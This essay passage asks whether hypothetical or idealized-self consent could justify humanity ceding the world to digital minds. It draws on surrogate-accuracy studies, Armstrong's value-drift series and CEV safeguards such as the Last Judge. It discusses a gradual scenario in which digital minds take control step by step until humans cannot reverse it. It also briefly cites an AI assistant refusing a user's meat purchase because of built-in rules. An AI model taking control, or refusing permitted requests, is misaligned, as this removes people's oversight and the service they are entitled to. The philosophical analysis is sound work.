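Ben-Moshe thinks the intern's view is easier to defend than that of a doctor who gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness because society considers the patient's religion mistaken. The intern appeals to a standard that comes from Mr. R. himself. But Ben-Moshe recognizes that a patient might resent being overruled by his ideal self as much as by a stranger, so he adds a second requirement. The patient must be able, at least in principle, to recognize that self's authority by deliberating from where he is now. Accepting it only after a blow on the head or some other nonrational conversion wouldn't be enough.

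This is a serious reply to Berlin. Ben-Moshe thinks that a paternalist who sincerely expects the patient to eventually agree should interfere only in ways that leave the patient able to think, and that doctors should have to keep explaining themselves to people who can hold them accountable. If Mr. R. talks through his situation over a long period and still wants to die, his doctors should concede that death may be what he really wants.

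Mara's case meets few of these conditions. Ben-Moshe's idealized self is only the present self with a better imagination or more coherent values. If Mara's idealized self came to favor the handover only after ten thousand subjective years as a digital mind, it is doubtful that Mara could reach that view by deliberation. Keeping Mr. R. on the ventilator also preserves his options, because he can repeat his request next month. The equivalent for Mara would be a delay while she thinks, and the handover is more like switching the ventilator off. Finally, Ben-Moshe defines paternalism as interference for a person's own good, so a defense of paternalism doesn't cover people who hand over the world for the sake of the digital minds.

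Ben-Moshe doesn't claim that Mr. R. has consented. He says that a patient who recognizes the authority of his ideal self is consenting, so there is no longer any paternalism to justify. Until the patient does, the doctors are acting against his will and need a justification.

### How well do people predict each other's wishes?

Hospitals rely on a modest form of hypothetical consent when a patient can't decide and has left no instructions. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) explain in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* that most American states direct doctors to a surrogate, usually a close relative. The surrogate is supposed to make the decision the patient would have made, a standard known as substituted judgment.

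In 2006, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler published a systematic review of how accurately surrogates predict which treatments patients would want. It covered 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Researchers described situations in which the patient would be unable to decide, such as a coma after a major stroke, and asked the patient whether he or she would want treatments like resuscitation. They separately asked the surrogate to predict the patient's answers. Across 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired responses, surrogates were right about 68 percent of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen were no more accurate than those the law assigned, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help. Several studies found that doctors were less accurate than surrogates.

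Later evidence is broadly similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median agreement of 71 percent, ranging from 33 to 100 percent, across studies of decisions about dementia and similar conditions. However, one small study in that review found that surrogates were more accurate if they had talked about the patient's preferences. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) describes research suggesting that surrogates' own values influence what they recommend for patients with dementia. People who claim to speak for Mara's idealized self could easily let their own values influence their claims too.

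An accuracy of 68 percent is also less impressive than it sounds. In one national survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75 percent of 1,311 adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Someone who gave that answer for everybody would be right three times in four without knowing anything about the individual respondents. Shalowitz and colleagues tried a simple rule of this kind, which predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 percent chance that they will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterward. The rule was right in 78.5 percent of cases, and surrogates in 78.4 percent, in the same scenarios, which were probably easier than average to predict.

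Researchers have since used AI to make such predictions. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One version used only demographic facts, another used information a hospital would probably have on file, and a third used more about the person's own preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, with an accuracy of up to 70.6 percent.

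In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, on 50 synthetic patients they had generated from the real choices of people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient chose between pairs of treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, limits on health, and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted 20 others with about 70 percent accuracy. After seeing only five, it got 53 percent right, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

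Future predictors could be more accurate than these results. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, propose training a language model on an individual patient's own writings, records and interviews. They cite a study outside medicine in which a model built from interviews predicted people's attitudes and preferences with about 85 percent accuracy, close to how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later. According to *Patient preference predictors revisited*, no clinic had adopted a patient preference predictor 18 years after the first was proposed.

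### Why a perfect prediction would not be enough

Suppose a system that always predicts people's medical choices correctly predicts that tomorrow Mara will agree to a knee operation. The surgeon still can't operate today while she is reading in the waiting room. He has to ask her, although he knows what she will say. Asking lets her use her power to consent or refuse, and until she uses it, she hasn't consented.

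*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates two parts of substituted judgment that are easy to confuse: the counterfactual question of what the patient would have decided, and the moral claim that doctors should act on the answer. A better predictor helps answer the question but doesn't support the moral claim. Doctors accept that claim for unconscious patients because those patients can't exercise their power to decide and somebody has to. They don't accept it for a patient who is awake and has the capacity to refuse.

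Even for unconscious patients, accuracy may not be all that matters. Shalowitz and colleagues ask whether it matters more which decision is made or who makes it, and they think the answer should depend partly on what patients and families want. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* takes up the related complaint that a prediction based on a patient's age, race or income doesn't reflect the patient's own values, even when it is right. In Enoch's terms, such a prediction might lead to treatment that fits the patient's deep commitments, but she has had no say in it.

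Medical predictors also have a different purpose from idealized-self theories. Earp and colleagues want to know what a patient preferred when she was last able to decide for herself. If she was a devout Jehovah's Witness, the right prediction is that she would refuse blood, whether or not her religion is true. A system that instead predicted what she would want after correcting her theology or living a thousand other lives could recommend the treatment she had spent her life rejecting.

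Researchers can test predictions of actual wishes by comparing them with what healthy people say they would want. Earp and colleagues admit that this test is imperfect, since nobody can confirm those answers with a patient who has lost capacity, and one who recovers may have been changed by the illness. But nobody can ever ask an idealized self what it wants, so even if a system predicted 99 percent of Mara's medical choices correctly, nobody would know how well it predicted her idealized self's wishes.

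In most contexts, Earp and colleagues want their system to inform surrogates and doctors rather than decide alone. Shalowitz and colleagues mention that people could also state in an advance directive whether a surrogate or a statistical prediction should determine their treatment. Someone who chooses the prediction uses her own power to consent. She knows roughly what she is authorizing and can change her mind while she still has capacity. Mara could in principle authorize an idealized self in the same way, and its verdict would then have some of the authority of her own decision. She hasn't done so, and predicting that she would under ideal conditions only provides more hypothetical consent.

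## Does agreement at every step of idealization make the result binding?

Mara would never let a self that had spent ten thousand years as a digital mind decide for her. But she might trust a version of herself that had thought for one more month, and that version might trust one that had thought for a year. If every version in a long series approves of the next, someone who thinks an idealized self's verdicts are binding could say that Mara's trust extends to the last one too.

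### Seven Armstrongs

Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, describes a series like this that ends very badly. He was objecting to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal for what a very powerful AI should do. Each version of Armstrong can change his own motives:

1. Armstrong 1 wants to be more altruistic and to value other people more.
2. Armstrong 2 wants to be more altruistic still. He makes himself a perfect utilitarian towards humans and starts caring more about animals.
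3. Armstrong 3 wonders why he should value humans more than animals, and extends his altruism equally to all sentient creatures.
4. Armstrong 4 worries that sentience isn't clearly defined and seems arbitrary anyway. He extends his altruism to all living things.
5. Armstrong 5 notices that viruses blur the line between living and nonliving things. He decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
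6. Armstrong 6 suspects that there is art in everything if the right person looks at it, so he makes himself value everything.
7. Armstrong 7 is distressed that animals eat each other and destroy valuable rocks. He decides to try to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in a world of stasis.

Armstrong thinks this kind of drift is possible but not inevitable, and he wants his initial values to prevail in any large conflict. He doesn't think Armstrong 7's values deserve any credit for having developed from his own, since torture could probably make him accept any values. He considers the objection that this case is different because he would become Armstrong 7 by a path he wanted to follow. He replies that now that he knows where the path leads, he must change it.

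Mara could start a similar series by wanting to be fairer to digital minds. The next Mara counts their welfare equally with her own, and the one after that sees human self-government as favoritism. A few steps later, she wants the human population to shrink because the energy humans use could support happier minds. None of these Maras disapproved of her own step when she took it.

### Why approval doesn't carry over

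Approval doesn't carry along a chain the way height comparisons do. If Ana is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cal, Ana must be taller than Cal. But a woman may trust her sister to choose a school for her children, and the sister may trust her own husband with any decision, without the woman trusting her brother-in-law to choose the school.

The standards for approving each step also change during the idealization. A mathematician can accept the last line of a long proof by checking one line at a time, because the same rules apply to every line. But Armstrong 6 approves of becoming Armstrong 7 partly because he values rocks. Armstrong 1 doesn't value rocks, so Armstrong 6's approval gives him little reason to approve of that step.

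Suppose each of the six transitions preserves 90 percent of what the earlier self cares about. Suppose also that the losses compound, so that each step removes a tenth of whatever remains of the original concerns. Armstrong 7 then shares

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

or about 53 percent of Armstrong 1's concerns, although no version gave up more than a tenth of his own. Smaller steps don't help if there are more of them. A hundred steps that each preserve 99 percent leave about 37 percent.

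The figure of 53 percent depends on how the losses are distributed. If each self replaces what it drops with new concerns, the share of original concerns left could be as high as 90 percent, when all the later losses fall on the new concerns, or as low as 40 percent, when they all fall on the original ones. Mara also can't learn from a percentage which concerns she would lose. If human self-government makes up a tenth of what she cares about, the first step could remove it and still preserve 90 percent.

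### Which step should be forbidden?

In a comment on Armstrong's post, Yudkowsky imagined showing the series to a young AI as an example of how CEV *shouldn't* work. The AI asks him to identify the first forbidden transition and state the general rule against it. The commenter cousin_it continued the joke by having the human, who isn't smart enough to answer, ask the AI for a little more intelligence. The AI then asks for a general rule about which upgrades are safe.

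Other commenters suggested steps to forbid. Manfred chose the first, because "more altruism" is too vague an instruction to preserve anyone's values. lukstafi thought the last step was wrong, while the earlier ones at least seemed to have reasons. Someone else pointed out that sentience can have a fuzzy boundary without all living things being equally sentient. moridinamael noticed that Armstrong 5 has merely resolved to value whatever is valuable, and hoped that more intelligent selves would catch such mistakes.

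These criticisms of the example are fair, but Armstrong told one critic to substitute another case of drift if this one didn't work. The general worry doesn't require bad reasoning. In Mara's series, how much she cares about digital minds compared with people changes gradually, without any obvious mistake about what those minds are like.

The arithmetic suggests that Armstrong 1 could answer the AI by limiting the total distance from his starting point instead of the size of each step. Suppose he refuses to defer to anyone who shares less than 80 percent of his concerns. Two transitions leave 81 percent and three leave 73, so the third is the first one forbidden, even though it is no bigger a change than either of the first two. But somebody has to choose the limit and find a way to measure the percentages. The rule also counts every change as a loss, even when a person gives up a concern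 because it rested on a mistake.

### Giving the first self a veto

The commenter moridinamael had assumed that Armstrong 1 would have to approve Armstrong 2 before the process continued. Armstrong 2 could argue his case, and nobody would need to delete Armstrong 1, who would remain the basis for judging the whole series. Another commenter, Carinthium, suggested simulating an argument between Armstrong 1 and Armstrong 7. If Armstrong 7 could persuade Armstrong 1 to accept the values of Armstrong 4 but no later ones, the process would stop at Armstrong 4.

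Viliam_Bur asked whether persuasion would include hypnosis and brainwashing. Carinthium replied that neither side could argue in a way that the other, if it had all the facts, would consider unfair. But as the commenter khafra objected, giving the first self all the facts would include telling him how the argument turns out, and deciding which facts are morally relevant is much of the original problem. If Mara's most advanced self has a thousand times her intelligence, it may also be able to win her over without breaking any rule she could state.

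The commenter nigerweiss proposed a look-ahead rule. Before changing its picture of someone's values, the AI would work out all the later changes the first one would lead to. If the person as they are now would object to the end result, the AI wouldn't make the first change. This would stop Armstrong's series at the start and protect Mara completely, as long as the predictions were right.

A veto for the actual person would also protect a racist's values from correction. As nigerweiss admitted, a profoundly racist person would never accept the non-racist values he would hold if he had more data and fewer biases. The suggested compromise was to let the idealized self move only two or three steps from the actual person, and to let it adjust that limit later if it approved. If each step preserved 90 percent of the person's concerns, two steps would leave 81 percent. But Armstrong 1 loses his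 veto again if a self two steps away can raise the limit.

Lukas Gloor thought giving the first self, Armstrong 1, a veto was a mistake. He compared it to an 18th-century white man rejecting rights for black people because the same reasons would lead to rights for women. Gloor argued that Armstrong 1 may not realize what his own values imply, so he shouldn't get a vote on the final result until he has gone through all the arguments. But Gloor didn't defend Armstrong 7 either. If CEV produced this series, the reasoning at each step, rather than the strange conclusion, would make him virtually certain that something had gone wrong.

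Gloor's comparison shows that horror at a conclusion isn't enough to refute it. But people today judge the 18th-century man by values that came later, and Armstrong 7 would also describe his own history as progress. A better reason to side against the man is that he believed false things about women and black people and ignored their claims. He would have been wrong about them even if all his later selves had agreed with him. A defender of replacement could likewise appeal to the claims of digital minds, but then he wouldn't need the chain of approving Maras.

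Vratko Polak compared Armstrong to children who notice that adults care more about work and less about play, and conclude that growing up is a problem to solve. CAE_Jones replied that adults mostly put up with work and checkbooks because they want to live at least as well as they did as children. If so, growing up changes what people do more than what they value, and the comparison gives less support to a series that replaces Mara's values. Armstrong said that the Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked, considered whether it would be moral, or even required, to allow beings with the intelligence of adults and the preferences of children.

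The commenter Larks suggested changing the process instead of adding a veto. In Armstrong's series, a wish about what kind of person to be keeps overriding the desires he already has. Larks preferred to let the wish and the desires adjust to each other until they were consistent, which would probably require less change overall. Armstrong 2 could then decide that he didn't want to be *that* altruistic. Mara could likewise moderate her wish to be fair when it started to threaten everything else she cares about.

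### Distance

Yudkowsky's 2004 paper on CEV already included some safeguards against runaway idealization. One uses what he calls distance, which measures how hard it would be to explain an idealized verdict to the actual person and how firm the steps leading to it were. At short distance, she would readily agree once someone explained the verdict. At medium distance, she would need a long education and a lot of argument before it became obvious in retrospect. At long distance, she would find it incomprehensible.

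Yudkowsky wanted distant selves to have more power to forbid things than to demand them. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that people's far-future selves would enormously value cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. He thought this might be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying existing cheesecakes. The same should apply when an extrapolation is hard to predict (he calls this spread) or contradicts itself (muddle). With too much of either, the AI should ask a programmer or shut down safely instead of guessing.

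By this standard, a distant Mara's endorsement of the handover should count for little, since it is a demand to do something specific and irreversible. Rephrasing it as a prohibition, such as "Don't keep the world from minds that need it more," would not give it more weight. Prohibitions count for more because they usually keep options open, and the handover closes options however it is worded.

Armstrong 7 doesn't fit this scale very well, because Armstrong 1 can understand his plan in a sentence and still reject it. Perhaps a long enough education would make the plan seem obvious to Armstrong 1, which would put it at medium distance, but someone would still have to decide whether the education had taught him something or changed his values.

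Yudkowsky also weakened this protection before he finished the paper. He came to think his rules about how much influence to give different verdicts might create too much inertia, and so might not belong in the AI's initial instructions. He could imagine turning the world over to a volition he couldn't comprehend, but he still had a strong reservation about doing so without a reason he could comprehend.

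Armstrong proposed that having very few end states is another warning sign. If people with very different values all end up in the same few places, the process probably determines the outcome more than their values do. He imagined a process that leads from ten trillion starting moralities to a thousand end states, an average of ten billion for each, and considered it clearly flawed. The commenter gjm disagreed, arguing that there may be far fewer satisfactory end states than starting points. Yudkowsky held that when several end states are possible, an AI should keep the acceptable options open and not choose among them itself.

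### The Last Judge

Another safeguard in the 2004 paper is a person called the Last Judge. The programmers would choose someone tolerant and broad-minded to look at the extrapolated outcome before the AI acts, and to answer only yes or no. Yudkowsky thought the final theory might need such a judge.

Allowing the judge only one answer prevents the judge from redesigning the future. In Yudkowsky's words, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Arbital suggests an extreme way to enforce this, in which the judge sits in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no. The programmers would then learn that the judge had rejected the outcome but not what it contained, so they couldn't adjust the AI to get the future they preferred.

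Yudkowsky also asked whether people in the past should have a veto over the future. He imagined Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Abolitionists might welcome the end of slavery, but he thought interracial marriage would disgust most of them, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea. He was certain that something about even a very good future would horrify people today. Arbital makes a similar point about ancient Greeks who look at their extrapolated values and find no glorious deaths in battle. But if they refuse to look, they might miss a mistake that turns their world into paperclips.

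A judge could therefore reject a good future or approve a bad one. Suppose the judge mistakenly approves one bad outcome in twenty, its mistakes are independent, and every design the programmers try is bad. The chance of approving a bad outcome is 5 percent with one try, about 14 percent with three and about 56 percent with sixteen. Yudkowsky would allow about three tries and thought people should be extremely reluctant to go through sixteen. His main concern was that programmers would keep trying until they got a result they liked, but the judge's own mistakes are another reason for a limit.

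It also matters who the judge is. The actual Mara would reject the handover at once. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* argues that a judge who is an idealized person might fail to stop a disaster. In its example, the designers try to idealize a man called Steve, but they misunderstand what a human mind is and produce something importantly different. This being fully understands the mistake and knows it doesn't come from a human, so it feels uncomfortable vetoing anything humans have started and lets a terrible plan go ahead. Steve doesn't understand the plan, but he would object if he did.

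Requiring the judge to approve of the procedure that produced it could make things worse. The same post describes Dave, a possible result of idealization who approves of any procedure that produces him. The requirement favors minds like his and excludes a judge who has noticed a flaw in the procedure. If the designers used similar methods to create the judge and to set the AI's goals, they could exclude the judge who would have seen what was wrong with the goals.

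Yudkowsky, who proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), didn't think its result would bind anyone. He thought it silly and dangerous to argue with one's own extrapolated volition, but he also wrote that CEV "has no moral authority" and that he wouldn't be obliged to change his opinions to match it. In a 2023 note on Arbital, he added that CEV probably wasn't a good thing for unenhanced humans to try to implement, even with a long time to deliberate.

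### Carlsmith's ghosts

Carlsmith describes a ghost version of himself whose advice he would trust a great deal. The ghost can leave his body and travel anywhere in space and time. It has unlimited patience and can replay events to see how they would have gone if something had been different. Other people's lives are vivid to it even when Carlsmith has forgotten about them. If the ghost told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen.

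At first, Carlsmith's ghost isn't much more intelligent than he is, can't understand anything he couldn't, and doesn't alter itself, which he says makes it easier to trust. He then lets it copy itself, use any technology, talk to any possible person, and experiment with its own mind, while crowds of copies watch for signs that an experiment is going wrong. Eventually the ghosts might build a civilization or a brain the size of a galaxy.

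Carlsmith would defer to the early ghosts on many things. As they become stranger, he still hopes they do well, but he becomes less confident in their values. In the end, he isn't sure there is a fact about whether they have gone wrong by his standards. He could still decide to adopt their values, but he would be choosing what to care about rather than discovering what he had cared about all along.

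This seems a sensible way for Mara to treat her series of idealized selves. If a ghost that had only watched the digital minds for a century told her that those minds suffer, she should probably believe it. She would have much less reason to defer if its distant successors told her that human self-government doesn't matter, even if each generation of ghosts had approved of the next. The copies that supervise the experiments can't restore her confidence by themselves, because their values may be drifting too.

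### Living through the steps

The actual Mara could also go through the changes herself. She might spend years talking to digital minds, come to care about them more, and support the handover at sixty. Nobody would then have to tell her that she *would* agree. If the decision instead relies on the simulated series, where only the last self holds the new values, the actual Mara has to live with it while still holding her old ones.

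At each stage of her own life, Mara can also refuse to go further. A defender might reply that a good simulation could let the simulated Mara stop whenever she likes, and that if she never does, that is good evidence that the actual Mara wouldn't either. But predicting that Mara won't refuse doesn't give her the chance to refuse.

Mara may also learn things by living through the steps. The commenter NancyLebovitz doubted how far anyone can extrapolate values that depend on experiences people haven't had. She compared this to business plans, which have limited use because companies find new opportunities by doing the work. lukstafi thought that working out one's own values is an essential part of being a person, so nobody can hand the job over entirely. If that is right, even a simulation that predicted Mara's final values perfectly would leave out something important to her.

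However, being able to stop doesn't guarantee that people stop in the right place. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* describes someone who sits down at midnight to play a computer game for ten minutes. At 12:10, another ten minutes seems harmless, and so on until sunrise. The player lived through every step and could have stopped at any of them, but at midnight would have rejected the night as a whole. The essay recommends committing early in the evening to a stopping point. Mara could likewise resolve never to support an irreversible handover, whatever she comes to think. But as William MacAskill argues in an interview with Wiblin (2026), people who lock in their best guesses forever risk locking in errors they can't yet see.

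A lived series of changes can end in bad values, just as a simulated one can. But living through the changes gives the final decision a different kind of authority, because the person is then deciding for herself. That authority would be doubtful if the digital minds had controlled her education or punished her whenever she disagreed.

Some philosophers want humanity as a whole to reflect in this way. *Long reflection*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a proposal by Toby Ord, MacAskill and others that humanity should first make itself safe from existential catastrophe, then spend a long time working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible with the universe's resources. The suggested lengths range from centuries to millions of years. One of the idea's proponents, in a passage that appears in *peterbarnett's shortform*, compares humanity to adventurers lost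 in the wilderness who may not know where they should end up but know they should get to higher ground first.

Mara wouldn't live to see the end of a reflection that lasted centuries unless medicine improved a great deal. If her descendants chose to cede the world after ten thousand years, or about three hundred generations, they would be deciding for themselves, and their decision wouldn't show that Mara had agreed. But it wouldn't override her either, whereas acting today on a prediction of what they would think would.

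While they reflect, people might instead gradually give digital minds control of the world, starting with the hospitals, then the courts and the army. People could really approve of each stage, but each would leave them less able to stop the next. Suppose every stage transfers a tenth of the control that humans still have, and that reversing the process requires more than half of all control. After six stages, humans have 53 percent and can still change their minds. After the seventh, they have 48 percent and can turn back only if the digital minds let them.

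## Can idealized selves give up the world on behalf of people who disagree?

Even if an idealized self's agreement counted as consent, Mara's idealized self could give up only what belongs to Mara. If four sisters inherit a house together, three of them can give away their own shares but not the fourth sister's, however good the cause. Consent ordinarily waives only the claims of the person who gives it, so even valid consent from most of humanity wouldn't waive the claims of the rest.

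Groups make decisions that bind people who disagree. If a town votes 60 to 40 to raise taxes, the 40 have to pay even though they haven't consented to the tax. The town's authority comes from things like a fair vote and the need for a common rule, and it has limits. Few people think a town could vote to take one resident's house, or forbid her to have children, just because she was outnumbered.

### How CEV combines wishes

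Yudkowsky uses the term "coherence" for the agreement that CEV requires. Coherence increases as more people actively agree, and as they hold their wishes with stronger feelings or a more settled philosophy. It decreases as more people actively disagree, but opposition counts for less if it is muddled or self-contradictory. The wishes that agree must also be fairly free of muddle and spread (unpredictability).

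CEV weighs the strength of preferences as well as the number of people who hold them. In Yudkowsky's example, a weak and muddled preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 percent. He also thinks it should be easier to counter coherence than to create it. He sets a higher standard for specific demands than for prohibitions, so the handover would need a great deal of agreement.

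If idealized selves disagree about something, CEV is supposed to leave it alone. Arbital gives the example of people who all want to avoid being destroyed by a paperclip-making AI but disagree about pizza toppings. CEV would protect them from the AI and let them choose their own toppings. If people's extrapolated wishes didn't agree on anything, the designers probably chose a bad way to extrapolate them.

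Leaving things alone, however, favors humans, who control the world now, so a digital mind that wanted a share could fairly complain. The best reply is that humans can still cede the world later, but nobody can undo their extinction.

### Ninety-five against five

Suppose humanity consists of 100 people, and 95 of their idealized selves endorse replacement. Mara's is one of the 95, although the actual Mara still refuses. Ines is in a different position, because both she and her idealized self oppose the handover, so she hasn't given even hypothetical consent. Suppose also that only 20 of the 100 actual people support it. The outcome then depends on both the rule and whose answers it counts:

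| Rule | Counting idealized selves (95 for, 5 against) | Counting actual people (20 for, 80 against) |
|---|---|---|
| The majority decides | Humanity cedes everything | Humanity cedes nothing |
| Each person has a veto | Humanity cedes nothing | Humanity cedes nothing |
| Each person controls an equal share | Humanity cedes 95 percent | Humanity cedes 20 percent |

Majority rule gives Ines no protection. CEV might give her some, since her side could make up for its small numbers by caring more. Yudkowsky offers no formula, but suppose each side's weight is its number of people multiplied by how strongly they feel. Five opponents could then block 95 supporters only if they felt more than 19 times as strongly. If objections counted double, because coherence is easier to counter than to create, the five would need to feel only about ten times as strongly.

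Trading votes in the kind of parliament Bostrom proposed could also help a determined minority. How well Ines does depends on what happens if the members can't agree. In Bostrom's original version, each member then has an equal chance of becoming dictator. Suppose Ines, like Mara, has a welfare of 80 if humans keep the world and 30 if they cede it, and cares only about that. Without a deal, she can expect

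(0.05 × 80) + (0.95 × 30) = 32.5,

so she would have to settle for anything better than 32.5. If failure to agree meant that nothing changed, she could hold out for something close to 80.

Thomas Cederborg found a worse problem with starting from a random dictator. Suppose 1 percent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell would be 100 times as bad as heaven would be good. If heaven is worth 1 to each of the others, their expected value without a deal is (0.99 × 1) − (0.01 × 100) = −0.01. They would therefore do better to let the 1 percent have everything in exchange for an outcome that is neither good nor bad for the others. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject that starting point.

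Giving everyone a veto would protect Ines completely, but it would also let one person block any treaty or public health measure. And it would stop Tomas, who has spent his career preparing for the handover, from giving up even his own share.

Dividing the world seems fairest, because Tomas can give up his share and Ines can keep hers. Ines can't object that she wanted all of the world to stay in human hands, because she has no more right to keep Tomas's share than he has to give away hers. If the division follows what actual people want, Mara can demand to keep her share, as Ines does. If it follows what idealized selves want, Mara loses her share because her idealized self agreed to give it up, even though she refuses.

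A division would be hard to carry out, because people can't split the climate or the law into a hundred parts. Once digital minds controlled 95 percent of everything, the five holdouts would also need a guarantee that they could keep their 5 percent. Still, that share is 500 times the 0.01 percent that humans would get under Shulman and Bostrom's compromise.

Disagreement also rules out the version in which humanity dies out. Five percent of today's population is about 400 million people, and if they went on having children, humanity would survive. To make humanity die out, someone would have to persuade all of them not to have children or prevent them from doing so.

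### Whose wishes count?

Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, argues that designers can't leave an AI to work out whose wishes count. Standard CEV extrapolates only the wishes of humans who are alive now. Moret compares this with extrapolating only men's wishes, or only those of the chief executive of the company that builds the AI. After enough reflection, men might come to care about women's interests as much as their own, but women would have good reason not to rely on it. Animals and digital minds would run a similar risk in relying on humans, and Moret thinks factory farming makes that risk look larger.

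Moret therefore proposes to include all sentient beings directly, mainly to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale, for example in vast numbers of simulated minds that people create for research or entertainment. Moret doesn't claim these reasons are conclusive, since attempting the broader version might create other problems.

Arbital suggests that animals may not need direct representation. Few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence, so a small group of humans who strongly objected should be able to prevent it. This argument is less reassuring for digital minds, because humans would gain a great deal by keeping the world for themselves.

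But if the digital minds take part, the verdict is no longer humanity's own. Suppose only 40 of the 100 human idealized selves endorse replacement, and 900 digital minds join and all endorse it. Support is then 94 percent, although most of the human selves are against it. If the digital minds make 9,000 copies of themselves, support rises to 99.4 percent without anyone changing their mind. With some rule about copies, such a process might still treat every mind fairly, but nobody could tell Mara that humanity had endorsed the result. Moret's comparison with men also applies in reverse, since humans would be relying on the goodwill of a much larger group.

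Arbital recommends extrapolating everyone's wishes partly because people who disagree about the answer may be able to agree on a procedure before they know its result. For example, two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can still agree to let an AI weigh the evidence. If Mara actually signed up to CEV for this reason, she would have some obligation to accept an outcome she disliked, but Ines, who didn't sign up, would have none.

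Building the result into an AI can also subject people to standards they don't share. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, describe an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat because of its built-in rules. They think the people who chose those rules may be coercing the user through the AI, but only if the user has no easy alternative. Someone who can use a different assistant, or walk to the butcher, is still free to buy meat. Ines would have no such alternative if a single superintelligence carried out the handover. Steingrüber and Baum add that letting everyone vote doesn't fully solve the problem, because the voting rules also need justification, and some people might reasonably reject them.

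### What could one person object to?

Contractualism gives individuals a stronger position than most moral theories do. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2020) discusses T. M. Scanlon's version, on which acting rightly means following principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A principle must be justifiable to each person, so we compare people's objections one at a time instead of adding up everyone's gains and losses.

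The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns has applied this theory to human extinction. Extinction would prevent millions of people from existing and end civilization. It might also cause living people pain, early death or psychological trauma. She argues that only these harms to living people can make extinction wrong on a contractualist view, because only they give some particular person an objection. On this view, if everyone freely stopped having children and nobody suffered as a result, extinction would wrong no one.

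Mara's own objections include her grief and the ruin of her life's projects. These may not be enough, since someone else could have a stronger objection to leaving humans in charge. Tomas could say that human rule would ruin *his* life's work. But he can give up his own share without affecting hers, so he has little ground for complaint if she keeps her share.

A digital mind might have a stronger objection. Comparing objections one at a time usually protects someone with a lot to lose from a crowd who would each gain a little. But a super-beneficiary gains enormously by itself. In the earlier example, one digital being gains 1,000 and Mara loses 50, so if only the size of the stakes matters, its objection is twenty times as strong as hers. A contractualist could answer that it also matters how badly off each would be. Someone left with 30 may have a stronger complaint than a being that has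 5,000 and wants 6,000.

On Finneron-Burns's view, it also matters whether the digital being exists yet, because a being that hasn't been created can't object to its absence. Once engineers create it, it can make a very large claim on everyone else, so people who want to keep the world have reason to be careful about which minds they create.

Johann Frick opposes extinction for a reason that doesn't depend on anyone's objection. He thinks humanity is valuable for its own sake because of its capacities for language, moral reasoning, art and science, and that this gives us reason to keep it flourishing. Finneron-Burns points out in *‘Humanity’* that digital minds might have all of these capacities. Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and Toby Ord would include any new moral agents that humans create. On their definitions, replacing humans with digital minds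 might not end humanity.

Finneron-Burns thinks it would, even if the machines could do everything people can, because it matters to us that members of our own species do these things. She defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. By this definition, humanity could survive the small-share version if the remaining people flourished. Mara wouldn't be satisfied, because she also wants them to govern themselves.

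### Children, the unborn and the dead

A five-year-old can't consent to the handover, and her parents probably can't consent for her. Parents may choose her school, but they are supposed to look after her future, and few people think they could sign away her right to vote. Her idealized self is also especially hard to predict, because so much depends on how she grows up. Yudkowsky's rule for such cases is to keep options open and wait. Children would also suffer much of the harm from a gradual extinction, because they would grow old in a world with hardly any younger people.

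It's less clear that Mara can appeal to great-grandchildren who will never exist. Frick and Finneron-Burns both deny that merely possible people have a claim to exist. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that neither theory rules out such claims. But every couple leaves countless possible children unconceived, and if each had a strong claim to exist, everybody would be doing wrong all the time.

Claims of this kind would also help Mara's opponents. If possible humans have a claim to exist, so do possible digital minds, and the same resources could support many more digital minds than humans.

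The small-share version raises a different problem. It leaves real descendants who could resent what their ancestors gave away, and nobody alive today can waive those complaints for them.

The dead may have claims too. In *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, Kaczmarek and Beard defend the Unfinished Business Account. It holds that when someone goes beyond her duty and makes a great sacrifice, reasonably believing that it will let later people achieve some greater good, later people wrong her if they fail to promote that good. Finneron-Burns doubts that this gives us a duty to prevent extinction. If it does, even a unanimous vote of the living wouldn't settle the matter, though some of the dead might have been happy with digital successors.

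### What do people say now?

The figure of 20 actual supporters in the example is invented, and surveys give only indirect evidence about the real number. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports on a nationally representative American survey with 3,500 responses from 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 63 percent supported banning AI smarter than humans, and 69 percent supported banning sentient AI.

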